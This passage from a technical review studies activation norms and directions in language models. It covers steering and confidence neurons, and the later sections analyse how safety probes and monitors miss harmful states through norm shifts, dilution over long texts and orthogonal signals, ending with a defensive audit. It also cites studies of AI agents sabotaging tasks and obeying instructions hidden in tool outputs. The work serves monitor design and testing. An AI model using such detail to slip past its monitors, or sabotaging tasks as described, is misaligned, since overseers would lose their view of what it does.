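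Leaving the sink out doesn't fully protect it, because steering other tokens changes their queries. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studies the simpler case of adding a vector λq_s directly to a head's queries. This raises the score of a token with key k by λ(q_s·k)/√d_head, where d_head is the head's width. Attention changes only if the tokens' scores rise by different amounts.

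In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 per cent of the attention. Stronger steering more often moved attention from these tokens to less important ones. Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the steering vector most responsible for this shift, which reduced the damage to other abilities by a factor of 5 to 7 and kept more than 95 per cent of the steering effect. Sinks receive so much attention that they will usually be among the protected tokens, so some of the benefit may come from keeping sinks intact.

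The safest default is not to steer any token with a norm more than ten times the median. Steering only the generated tokens also leaves the first token unedited, but it may still edit punctuation that acts as a sink. An experimenter might have a reason to edit the sink. *BOS Summary* (2026), for example, treats the sink as a possible target in vision-language models, citing evidence that it carries information about the whole input. When editing the sink, it is better to steer it separately and measure its share of attention before and after.

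### Choosing the layer, the angle and the length

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives a good example of how to choose these settings without fooling oneself. Raj steered seven behaviours in four chat models by fixed addition. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer with the largest effect, then the strongest useful coefficient that kept the drop in scores on three ability tests within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then made no further changes and tested on fresh data whether the claim held up.

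The behavioural effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the selection data and the fresh data. The ability limits held less reliably. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings both worked and stayed within the limit on fresh data, compared with 72.7 per cent at 3 points and 76.8 per cent at 5.

Some of the failures at the 1-point budget may be noise. Raj required the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay within the budget, and the tests had 1,172 to 1,500 questions. If steering corrected 2.5 per cent of 1,500 answers and made another 2.5 per cent wrong, accuracy would not change, but the lower end of the interval would be about 1.1 points below zero. The setting would fail despite doing no net harm, so a strict budget needs a larger test.

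Raj compared layers using the same coefficient, although the ratio of the vector's length to the state's norm differs between them. A layer could come out best just because its state was turned further. The following procedure keeps Raj's order but sets the steering strength by angle.

1. Record the median norm at each candidate layer, using only the positions that will be steered. Exclude tokens above ten times the median.
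2. Compute the concept direction at each layer from data that will not be used again. Start with the plain difference between the class averages, even if another direction makes a better probe. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions lay closer to this difference than the best probing directions did.
3. Note the length of that difference as a fraction of the median norm. If it is one-seventh, a step that long turns an orthogonal state by about 8 degrees, and a turn of 45 degrees goes far beyond the contrast in the data.
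4. Choose the layer by applying the same small turn at each one, in both directions, and measuring the behaviour.
5. At that layer, try γ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, skipping tokens that already exceed the target. Measure the behaviour in freely written text as well as in multiple choice, along with perplexity and general ability. Keep the smallest angle that gives most of the effect.
6. Only then vary the length. Compare the original norm with the norm that addition would produce, √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) times the original, and with β = 1.2. Below γ = 0.3 the choice should hardly matter. If it matters a lot, try a smaller turn before a longer vector.
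7. Fix the layer, γ and β, and test them on fresh data. Turn the same tokens by the same angle towards random directions as a control. Include an ability that played no part in the selection, since Raj found that settings which passed the protected tests could still damage others.

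## Known cases in which magnitude carries information

Probes that use only the norm perform close to chance on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, but magnitude carries information in some other cases. Some of that information is merely readable. For example, a probe can predict parse depth from the norm, but only very weakly. The table grades the main cases by whether the network also uses the information. Only two of these cases involve the norm of a whole vector.

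| Information | Magnitude that carries it | Evidence that the network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of tokens in a memorised sequence | Length of each token's contribution to the state | Strong, in small recurrent networks |
| Confidence in the next token | Projection on directions that the output layer nearly ignores | Strong, in several transformers |
| Pull towards common tokens | Projection on a token-frequency direction | Good, in a few small transformers |
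| How informative a word is | Norm of the word's embedding | None in transformers |
| Whether the model knows a named subject | Norm of the subject's state | None |

### Sequences stored at different scales

A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and has to keep everything it will need later in a single state of fixed size. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to memorise up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The smallest networks, with states of 48 or 64 numbers, stored the tokens at every position along the same directions but at a different scale for each position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next.

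Their toy model multiplies the scale by 0.4 at each step. Suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The sequence ABA becomes

1·(1, 0) + 0.4·(0, 1) + 0.16·(1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

The first coordinate is larger, so the first token is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.16, 0.4), so the second token is B. Subtracting (0, 0.4) leaves (0.16, 0), so the third token is A. This works whenever the factor is below 0.5, because the combined weight of the later tokens is then less than the weight of the current one. With a factor of 0.4, the later tokens add up to at most 0.67 times the current token's weight.

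In every three-token sequence the two coordinates sum to 1.56, so the first coordinate is enough to identify the state.

| Sequence | AAA | AAB | ABA | ABB | BAA | BAB | BBA | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

All eight states lie on one line, so a linear probe for any position, whatever its direction, can only place a cutoff somewhere along that line. For the first position, any cutoff between 0.56 and 1.00 classifies all eight sequences correctly. For the second, the correct answers along the line are A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B, and the best cutoff classifies six sequences correctly. For the third, the answers alternate between A and B, and the best cutoff classifies five correctly.

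In trained networks with states of 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1 per cent of the time and a small neural network 4 per cent, while a probe that decoded and removed one token at a time reached 97 per cent. To test whether the network uses the scales, Csordás and colleagues added to the state the difference between a new token's vector and the old one's, scaled for the position they wanted to change. The network then repeated the edited sequence correctly 87 per cent of the time, whereas swapping a separate subspace for each position never worked.

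In networks with 1,024 dimensions, swapping subspaces worked every time, so those networks had a direction-based code. The scaled edit also worked 94 per cent of the time there, so its success alone is weak evidence of a magnitude-based code. The case that the small networks use such a code also depends on the subspace edits failing in them. The small networks probably differ because they have less space. Nearly 300 combinations of token and position don't fit easily into 64 dimensions, although 30 tokens do.

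An onion code violates the assumption that each position has its own fixed direction, but it does not encode the sequence in the norm of the state. AAB and BBA have the same norm, 1.41, although they differ at every position. Dividing by the norm would preserve most of the code, because it keeps the ratio between the coordinates. Only sequences whose states point the same way, such as A, AA and AAA, would become indistinguishable.

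A later test suggests that scaling alone is too simple a description even of recurrent networks. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied a network that repeats English words sound by sound. The change that each sound made to the network's state shrank with position, as the onion account predicts, but it also rotated, so that the same sound at distant positions produced nearly orthogonal changes. Edits that scaled and rotated the vectors produced the intended non-word 72 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the original onion edits. Most of the difference came from the fourth position onwards, where the scales are too similar to tell apart.

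The rotation helped with only one formula for the shrinking scale. It raised accuracy from 64 to 72 per cent with a steady-decay formula but lowered it from 65 to 62 per cent with the original onion formula. Momeni and colleagues also studied only one network.

Neither study tested a transformer. A transformer has less need for such a code, because attention can access the state of each earlier token. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion codes could still appear in transformers, since large models have many more features than dimensions.

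### Neurons that lower confidence

At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix turns the normalised last state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last feed-forward block that have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen of the 768 dimensions, which the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. They affect the prediction through the final normalisation.

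In a hypothetical model of width 100, RMSNorm without gains scales every state to length 10. The last state has only two nonzero components, and the output layer uses only the first. The gap between the logits of the two competing tokens is 0.4 times this first component after normalisation.

| Last state | Norm | After normalisation | Logit gap | Top token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | (10, 0) | 4.0 | 98.2% |
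| (3, 4) | 5 | (6, 8) | 2.4 | 91.7% |
| (5, 0) | 5 | (10, 0) | 4.0 | 98.2% |

Writing 4 into the ignored component leaves the same token on top but makes the other token more than four times as likely. The last row shows that the norm alone doesn't have this effect, because the state (5, 0) is as long as (3, 4) but gives the same prediction as (3, 0). The signal is the share of the state in the ignored component, which depends on the state's direction, and a probe along that component would easily detect it.

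Earlier tools did not detect this direction because of how they treat normalisation. Direct logit attribution, a standard way of measuring what a component contributes, multiplies the component's output by the unembedding matrix while holding the normalisation scale fixed. In the example, the concept score falls from 1 to 0.6, but direct logit attribution gives the second component an effect of zero, and the projection on the first component stays at 3.

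There is good evidence that real models use this mechanism. Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in loss, once normally and once with the normalisation scale frozen. Freezing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect for six of the confidence neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found such confidence neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, so the mechanism works with RMSNorm as well as LayerNorm.

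They also gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which makes the model very confident about what comes next. During the repeat, they capped one neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70 per cent. The neuron had been making the model's predictions less confident. On ordinary text, this raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong.

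Removing normalisation is a more direct test. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced each token's scale in GPT-2's LayerNorm with a fixed average and fine-tuned the models to adapt. Fixing any of the top three confidence neurons at its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened these neurons, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of normalisation.

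The modified model was overconfident, with average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53, but Baroni and colleagues think the loss of these neurons explains only part of this. They also show how much the frozen scale affects direct logit attribution in general. The method's estimates for GPT-2 Small's attention heads were off by 49 per cent of the average true effect, and this error fell to zero when normalisation was removed.

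*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same confidence neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence between them. But the comparison used the neurons' weights, and the same neuron could fire more strongly in one model than in the other. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that disabling the neurons had a larger effect than disabling random neurons on whether models answered from the context or from stored knowledge. Shrinking all the logits equally can't change which token ranks first, so the neurons may do more than regulate confidence.

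### Word embeddings and information content

Skip-gram, an older system like GloVe, learns each word's vector by using it to predict nearby words. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, showed that the squared norm of this vector tracks how much information a word carries about its neighbours. They measured this information as the KL divergence between the distribution of words near the given word and the distribution of words in general. The divergence was 0.04 for "the", which appears next to almost anything, and 10.3 for "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings.

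The link follows from how the model makes predictions. The probability of a neighbour depends exponentially on the inner product between the two words' vectors, so a longer vector moves the prediction further from the general distribution. For small movements,

2·KL(w) ≈ (u_w − ū)ᵀ G (u_w − ū)

Here u_w is the word's vector before it is scaled to length 1, ū is the average vector and G is the covariance of the neighbours' vectors. Suppose there are only two possible neighbours, equally common overall, and a word's vector separates their logits by 0.5. Their probabilities become 62 and 38 per cent, and the divergence is 0.030. Doubling the vector changes the probabilities to 73 and 27 per cent and raises the divergence to 0.111, nearly four times as large.

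In a text of 17 million words, the raw squared norm explained 83 per cent of the variance in KL divergence among words that occurred more than 1,000 times. A word seen only ten times seems to have very distinctive neighbours even if the text is shuffled, so Oyama and colleagues subtracted a baseline for words of similar frequency. This raised the AUROC for telling proper nouns from verbs by squared norm from 0.66 to 0.84, which shows that the raw norm largely reflects word frequency.

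Skip-gram doesn't normalise its vectors, so their length affects its predictions by construction, but this can't be assumed of a transformer. Oyama and colleagues found a similar but looser relationship in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2. They measured the squared distance between the final vector and a reference vector whose prediction was close to the general distribution. In Llama 2, the final vector has already passed through RMSNorm, so this distance can't reflect the norm of the residual stream. They didn't change any lengths, so for transformers the result shows only that the information can be read from the vectors.

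### Strength along a known direction

Many properties come in degrees, and the size of the projection on one direction is a natural way to represent a degree. The norm changes little with the degree, although such cases are often described as magnitude carrying information. Suppose that the rest of a state has length 20 and a feature at right angles to it has strength 2, 4 or 6. The norm is then 20.1, 20.4 or 20.9, so tripling the strength lengthens the state by only 4 per cent, which is less than the ordinary variation between tokens. The concept score still rises from 0.10 to 0.29 after dividing by the norm, almost in proportion to the strength. This may be why probes for sentiment perform nearly as well when given only directions, though one sparse autoencoder is an exception.

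Stolfo and colleagues found a causal example in another group of neurons in the last block of Pythia-410M. When a model is unsure, its predictions tend to move towards the overall frequency of each token. These neurons control how far the predictions move by shifting the logits along a direction built from the logarithms of the token frequencies. When the researchers disabled the neurons but restored the logits' component along that direction, much of the damage disappeared.

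The sign of the projection can be misleading. One of the neurons brings predictions closer to the token frequencies by writing against the frequency direction. This suppresses common tokens, which the model would otherwise predict even more often than their frequency warrants. Someone who knew the direction but hadn't tested the neuron's effect could easily have concluded that it moves predictions away from the token frequencies.

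Token position is a second example, and it contrasts with the onion code. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined attention heads that write a token's distance from the start of the text into the residual stream. The heads encoded position in the coordinates of their output, which traced a smooth curve along two fixed axes as the text went on. A probe needs both axes to follow the curve, but it doesn't need the output's norm, which was only weakly related to position, with a correlation of at most 0.31.

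There is less evidence of this kind for properties such as intensity or certainty. Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiments come closest, since the strength of the effect depended far more on the angle than on the norm.

### Norm as a sign of hallucination or unusual input

A model's internal state might be weaker when it processes the name of a person or place it has seen little about. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 12,000 factual prompts in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They divided LLaMA-3-8B's wrong answers into two groups by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the prediction changed. Answers in one group hardly depended on the name and were close to guesses. Those in the other came from a strong but misleading association, such as answering "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born.

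In the middle layers, the subject's state was on average about 5 per cent shorter for guesses than for correct answers. For errors of association, it was as long as for correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues give no detection score for the norm alone, but a rough estimate is possible. If norms within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 per cent, which is typical of the last prompt token in Llama models, a 5 per cent difference between the groups' mean norms gives an AUROC of about 0.67. A standard deviation of 15 per cent gives 0.59. Both are far below the scores of the detectors they tested.

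| Detector | Guesses | Errors of association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Popularity does nearly as well as the probes on guesses, and it probably also explains the norm. Cheang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that names that appear often in training produce states with larger norms. In skip-gram, by contrast, rarer words tend to have vectors with larger norms. A large norm may therefore indicate familiarity in one model or layer and unfamiliarity in another.

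Familiarity is much easier to detect from how activity is spread across neurons than from its total amount. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. From the activations a_i inside a feed-forward block, Brzezinka computed each neuron's share, p_i = a_i²/Σa_j², and then summed the squared shares. The sum is 1 if all the activity is in one neuron and 0.25 if it is split equally among four. Doubling every activation leaves the sum unchanged, so the measure does not depend on the norm.

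This measure or a related one based on entropy, whichever did better, separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the model. A trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00, while the entropy of the first answer token reached 0.68 to 0.83 and the number of tokens in the name reached 0.61 to 0.68. Famous and obscure real athletes were just as easy to separate, so the result doesn't depend on invented names looking odd. Picking the best layer inflates such scores, but they were still 0.93 to 0.97 when Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half.

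However, a model can recognise a name and still get the facts wrong. Among famous athletes, neither measure reliably separated correct answers from wrong ones. The smallest model recognised the names almost perfectly, but under strict marking its answers were not fully correct for any of the athletes.

The clearest evidence on how the norm affects detection of unusual inputs comes from image classifiers, where it makes detection worse. A common detector uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training data, counting a deviation as larger in directions where the training data vary less. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that in several models this distance mostly followed the norm of the features, so the detector missed unusual images with small norms. When the researchers halved the norms of the unusual images' features in one model, the detector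 accepted all of them as normal. Scaling every feature vector to the same length greatly improved detection.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports a useful norm, but only after scaling the whole vector to length 1. Unusual images then had a larger component in the directions that ordinary images use least. This is again a difference in direction, since vectors of the same length can have different components, such as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

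Any signal from the norm also has to improve on what the model's output already shows. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the information available from outputs into one strong baseline. Adding the hidden states to it raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. The norm is a single number computed from those states, so a norm-based detector that scores well on its own may add almost nothing to such a baseline.

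## What a monitor built on directions can miss

The signals known to lie in a state's norm are mostly weak. But the norm can also mislead a monitor when the thing it should detect has a clear direction. The kind of error depends on which score the designer compares with the alarm threshold:

- A projection monitor uses r·c, the state's length along a concept direction s. A linear probe with a threshold is a monitor of this kind.
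- A cosine monitor uses the concept score c alone.
- An SAE monitor uses the coefficient of one feature, which is roughly a projection plus a learned offset.

### Three monitors on the same states

Suppose the projection monitor has a threshold of 5 and the cosine monitor a threshold of 0.25. The SAE feature has an encoder vector of length 1 along s, an offset of −2 and an alarm threshold of 3.

| State | Projection | Cosine | SAE feature |
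|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 20, cosine 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Norm 30, cosine 0.2 | 6.0 (alarm) | 0.20 | 4.0 (alarm) |
| Norm 8, cosine 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.60 (alarm) | 2.8 |

The states of norm 20 and norm 30 point the same way, so the next block receives the same input from both, but the projection monitor raises an alarm only for the longer one. It misses the state of norm 8, which matches the concept three times as closely. The SAE monitor makes the same decisions, because its offset is −2 and a coefficient above 3 therefore corresponds to a projection above 5. The offset also exaggerates differences in norm, so the state of norm 30 has twice the coefficient of the state of norm 20, though it is only 50 per cent longer.

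The next table starts from the state of norm 20 and cosine 0.2 and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Projection | Cosine | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state grows by 50% | 4 → 6 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 2 → 4 |
| Only the part along s grows by 50% | 4 → 6 | 0.20 → 0.29 | 2 → 4 |
| A new part of length 20 appears, at right angles to s and to the state | 4 → 4 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 2 → 2 |

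A cosine monitor cannot detect a change in the norm alone, because the norm cancels out of its score. A projection monitor does respond, but it cannot distinguish growth in the whole state from growth in only the part along s, since either can raise its score from 4 to 6. If the cosine is negative, an increase in the norm alone lowers the score and moves it further from an alarm. For example, when a state with a cosine of −0.2 grows from norm 20 to norm 30, its score drops from −4 to −6.

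None of the three monitors detects a signal at right angles to s, and adding such a signal can stop the cosine monitor from raising an alarm. For example, a state of norm 20 and cosine 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.25, but adding a signal of length 20 at right angles to s lowers the cosine to 0.21 while the projection stays at 6. The next block also receives a weaker signal along s. Whether this counts as a miss depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect that the concept is present or that it strongly influences what the model does next.

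An SAE monitor can also miss a feature because, under TopK, other features can push it out of the selection. If the SAE normalises each token first, the monitor behaves much like a cosine monitor. A suppressed feature can also matter without showing up in its own activation. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-2B by separating harmful prompts that the model refused from benign ones. A probe on the features' raw activations reached an AUROC of about 0.67. A probe that also used how well the state matched each feature's encoder and how far the feature was suppressed reached 0.79 with 46 times fewer features. Those features had already passed ablation tests, so their good score is unsurprising.

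Monitoring many features covers more directions than monitoring one. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends probes on SAE features over probes on raw activations when computing power is limited during deployment.

### A threshold after a norm shift

A threshold that worked when it was set can fail if norms change. Suppose projections are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 2 for benign texts and 5 for harmful texts. A threshold of 4.33 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing every norm by 20 per cent while keeping every direction the same.

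| Norms | Benign texts flagged | Harmful texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 0.03% | 34% |
| Unchanged | 1.0% | 75% |
| 20% longer | 5.4% | 92% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in all three rows, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order. A cosine monitor would not be affected at all.

Real model updates produce a similar pattern. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. They then replaced the model with a newer version but kept the same probe and threshold. When Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 replaced v0.1, the share of harmful prompts flagged fell from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent, although the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. When the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 replaced the base model, the false-alarm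 rate rose from 1.0 to 15.1 per cent, although the AUROC fell by only 0.006. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

These probes average the states over tokens and standardise each coordinate, so they are projection monitors. The mean and spread of the benign scores explained most of the changes in the false-alarm rate. Across 63 tests, adjusting for both reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90 per cent of cases, while adjusting for the mean alone did so in 73 per cent. A norm shift changes both the mean and the spread, but a change in direction can too, and the analysis does not distinguish between these causes.

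Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiments point to direction as an important cause. They trained Mistral-7B v0.1 for 25 steps on either safety data or general instructions and measured how far the average benign state moved, in units of each coordinate's standard deviation. The safety data moved it 51 units at a cosine of 0.041 with the probe direction, or about 2.1 units along that direction. The general instructions moved it 29 units, almost none of it along the probe direction. At the old threshold, the share of harmful prompts flagged rose by 27 points after training on the safety data and by 4 points after training on the general instructions. So the total size of a change in the states is a poor guide to its effect on a monitor.

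If only the scale or centre of the scores has moved, a new threshold is enough. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to within 2 per cent of its target without new labels. A new threshold doesn't help when the update or the input has rotated the states so that harmful and benign ones overlap more. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors strongly rotate the state at the affected token. These errors cut detection by 12 points at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and a new threshold alone did not restore it. Reading the state at a later position reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

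Setting the threshold also requires enough data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that setting a threshold with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5 per cent takes at least 59 independent benign cases, or 299 for a limit of 1 per cent. If the alarm applies to whole tasks, the cases must be whole tasks, not single steps. When a monitor checks ten steps of a task and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 40 per cent of harmless tasks will set it off.

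Gao's own test shows that a monitor can rank cases well and still miss harmful ones. One monitor watched an AI agent for signs that it would follow instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to give 5 per cent false alarms. The sample is small, and the test gives no evidence linking the failure to norms.

### How published monitors treat the norm

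Anthropic's monitor for Claude is a linear probe that reads the activations of all layers at once. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes no step that normalises these activations first. Activation norms usually grow with depth, so without rescaling, the probe would receive larger inputs from later layers, and training might favour those layers for that reason alone. The probe performed worse when it used fewer layers, so the earlier layers may still contribute.

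During training, this probe averages its scores over 16 tokens, which reduces the effect of a single extreme token. If 15 tokens score −3.6 and one scores 12, the average is −2.6, which doesn't trigger an alarm. If the extreme token scores 96, the average is 2.6, which does, so smoothing does not protect against a very long state that happens to align with the probe. In deployment, a moving average replaces the 16-token window.

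In their offline tests, Cunningham and colleagues cut every text to at most 20,000 tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. At that threshold, the probe missed about 1.4 per cent of harmful exchanges from a fixed test set. In a month-long trial on real traffic, a probe of this kind sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent.

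In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tested probes on much longer texts. The basic probe averages w·h over the raw states of one middle layer. The researchers chose its threshold on short texts by minimising an error that weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They then tested the probe on requests for help with cyberattacks, some placed among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code.

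| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Dilution can explain why averaging scores over a text fails, even if norms don't change. If a 500-token attack scores 10 points above the rest of a 900,000-token text, it raises the average by less than 0.006. Taking the maximum score avoids this, but then any one of hundreds of thousands of tokens can set off an alarm. In one variant, the maximum produced false alarms on 44 per cent of long texts. States with large norms are a plausible cause, but the published error rates are not broken down by norm.

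In the same study, an automated search for better designs produced one probe that does normalise its input, applying LayerNorm to each state first. This probe missed 4.8 per cent of long attacks. The search also changed the pooling and added learned gates, so the result doesn't show what the normalisation contributed.

The closest thing to a separate test comes from HERALD, a cosine monitor described in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026). HERALD computes the cosine between the last token's state and a "harm" direction at every layer, then gives a small neural network seven numbers that describe how the cosine changes with depth. The paper uses F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, to compare versions with and without normalisation.

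| Scaled to length 1 | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Harm direction only | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Harm direction and state | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Scaling the states improved F1 by 1.2 to 1.5 points, so the norm hurt this monitor more than it helped. This may be mostly because norms grow across layers, not because they differ between prompts. HERALD treats a steady rise in the projection across layers as a sign of harm, and growing norms produce such a rise even when the cosine stays constant. Dividing each layer's states by that layer's median norm would remove this growth but keep the differences between prompts. The comparison doesn't include that version, or one that gives the classifier the norm as a separate input.

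| Monitor | Normalisation | Pooling | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | None described | Smoothing over tokens | 0.1% refusals on WildChat |
| *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, basic probe | None | Average over tokens | Lowest weighted error |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Each state to length 1 | Last token, all layers | Estimated probability of 0.5 |
| Shire and Kim | Each coordinate standardised | Average over tokens | 1% of benign prompts |

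None of these studies reports error rates by norm or tests whether the norm adds information to the monitor's score.

### Weighing the evidence

The main evidence that direction-based monitors miss little comes from Aparin and Gaintseva's probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, which lost less than a point of accuracy without the norm. HERALD improved when it ignored the norm. Probes can also work well as monitors in demanding settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used them to detect sabotage by AI agents at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. On its largest Qwen model, the share of steps flagged after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe than for a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

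Those probes covered only three concepts, though, and a monitor may have to detect deception, sabotage or requests for dangerous information. The largest change in the probes' accuracy was only 0.9 percentage points, but that is nine times the 0.1 per cent rate of false alarms that Anthropic's tests allowed. A small group of long states could cause enough false alarms to reach that limit while hardly affecting accuracy.

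There is little evidence that the norm would catch what directions miss. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares the norms of hidden states at each layer for ordinary prompts and for prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its plots average over prompts, so they don't show whether the two groups overlap little enough for a monitor to separate them.

Most of the misses with a known cause have causes other than leaving out the norm. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that probes on the last token miss evidence at earlier tokens, and that the missed prompts differ from benign ones along other directions. *False Sense of Security* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests learn trigger words and the form of instructions, so they do badly on new kinds of text. The blog post *detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* gives an example of this sort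 of error, in which a probe flagged a sentence about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit. Adding the norm would be unlikely to fix any of these problems.

A cosine monitor probably loses little information about the concepts tested so far. The more immediate risk for a projection monitor is that its threshold will be wrong for unusually long or short states. Both conclusions are easy to check for a particular monitor.

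### An audit

1. Record the norm, the cosine and the projection for every state that the monitor scores, along with the type of token and its position. Treat first tokens, template tokens, punctuation and tokens above ten times the median norm as separate types.

2. Divide the ordinary tokens into four equal groups by norm and compute false alarms and misses in each at the deployed threshold. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent overall could consist of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6 per cent in the four groups. By Gao's formula, confirming a limit of 1 per cent in every group takes at least 299 independent benign cases per group, or about 1,200 in total. If the monitor pools over a text, group the texts by the norm of the pooled state and check that the groups don't simply reflect text length.

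3. Add the norm as an input. Fit one small classifier on the cosine alone and another on the cosine and the logarithm of the norm, using norms from several layers if possible. Compare them on new data at the same false-alarm rate. As a control, shuffle the norms between examples and fit the second classifier again. If the true norms help and the shuffled ones don't, the norm carries information, though text length or word frequency may still be the real source.

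4. Train a nonlinear probe twice, on raw states and on states scaled to length 1. If it beats a linear probe on the scaled states, the linear one is missing information in the directions. If the raw version beats the scaled one, the norm probably helps. In one comparison in *Telling FIBS*, an ensemble of small neural networks scored 0.94 and an ensemble of linear probes 0.89. Tune both kinds of probe equally well, because a badly trained linear probe makes any alternative look good. On public datasets, the linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached at least 0.94.

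5. Retest after every change to the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning with small added weight matrices degraded 43 per cent of the monitors tested, compared with 1.5 per cent for storing the weights at lower precision. Run stored benign texts through the new model and count how many exceed the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, this count identified 94 per cent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC identified 2 per cent.

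6. If the count has changed, rescale the new states so that their median norm matches the old one and count again. If the old rate returns, a norm shift was the likely cause and a new threshold should be enough. Otherwise, the directions have probably moved. Score labelled harmful texts as well, because a new threshold can restore the false-alarm rate while detection remains poor. If it does, retrain the probe with examples from deployment. In the post on high-stakes interactions, 32 labelled examples raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.
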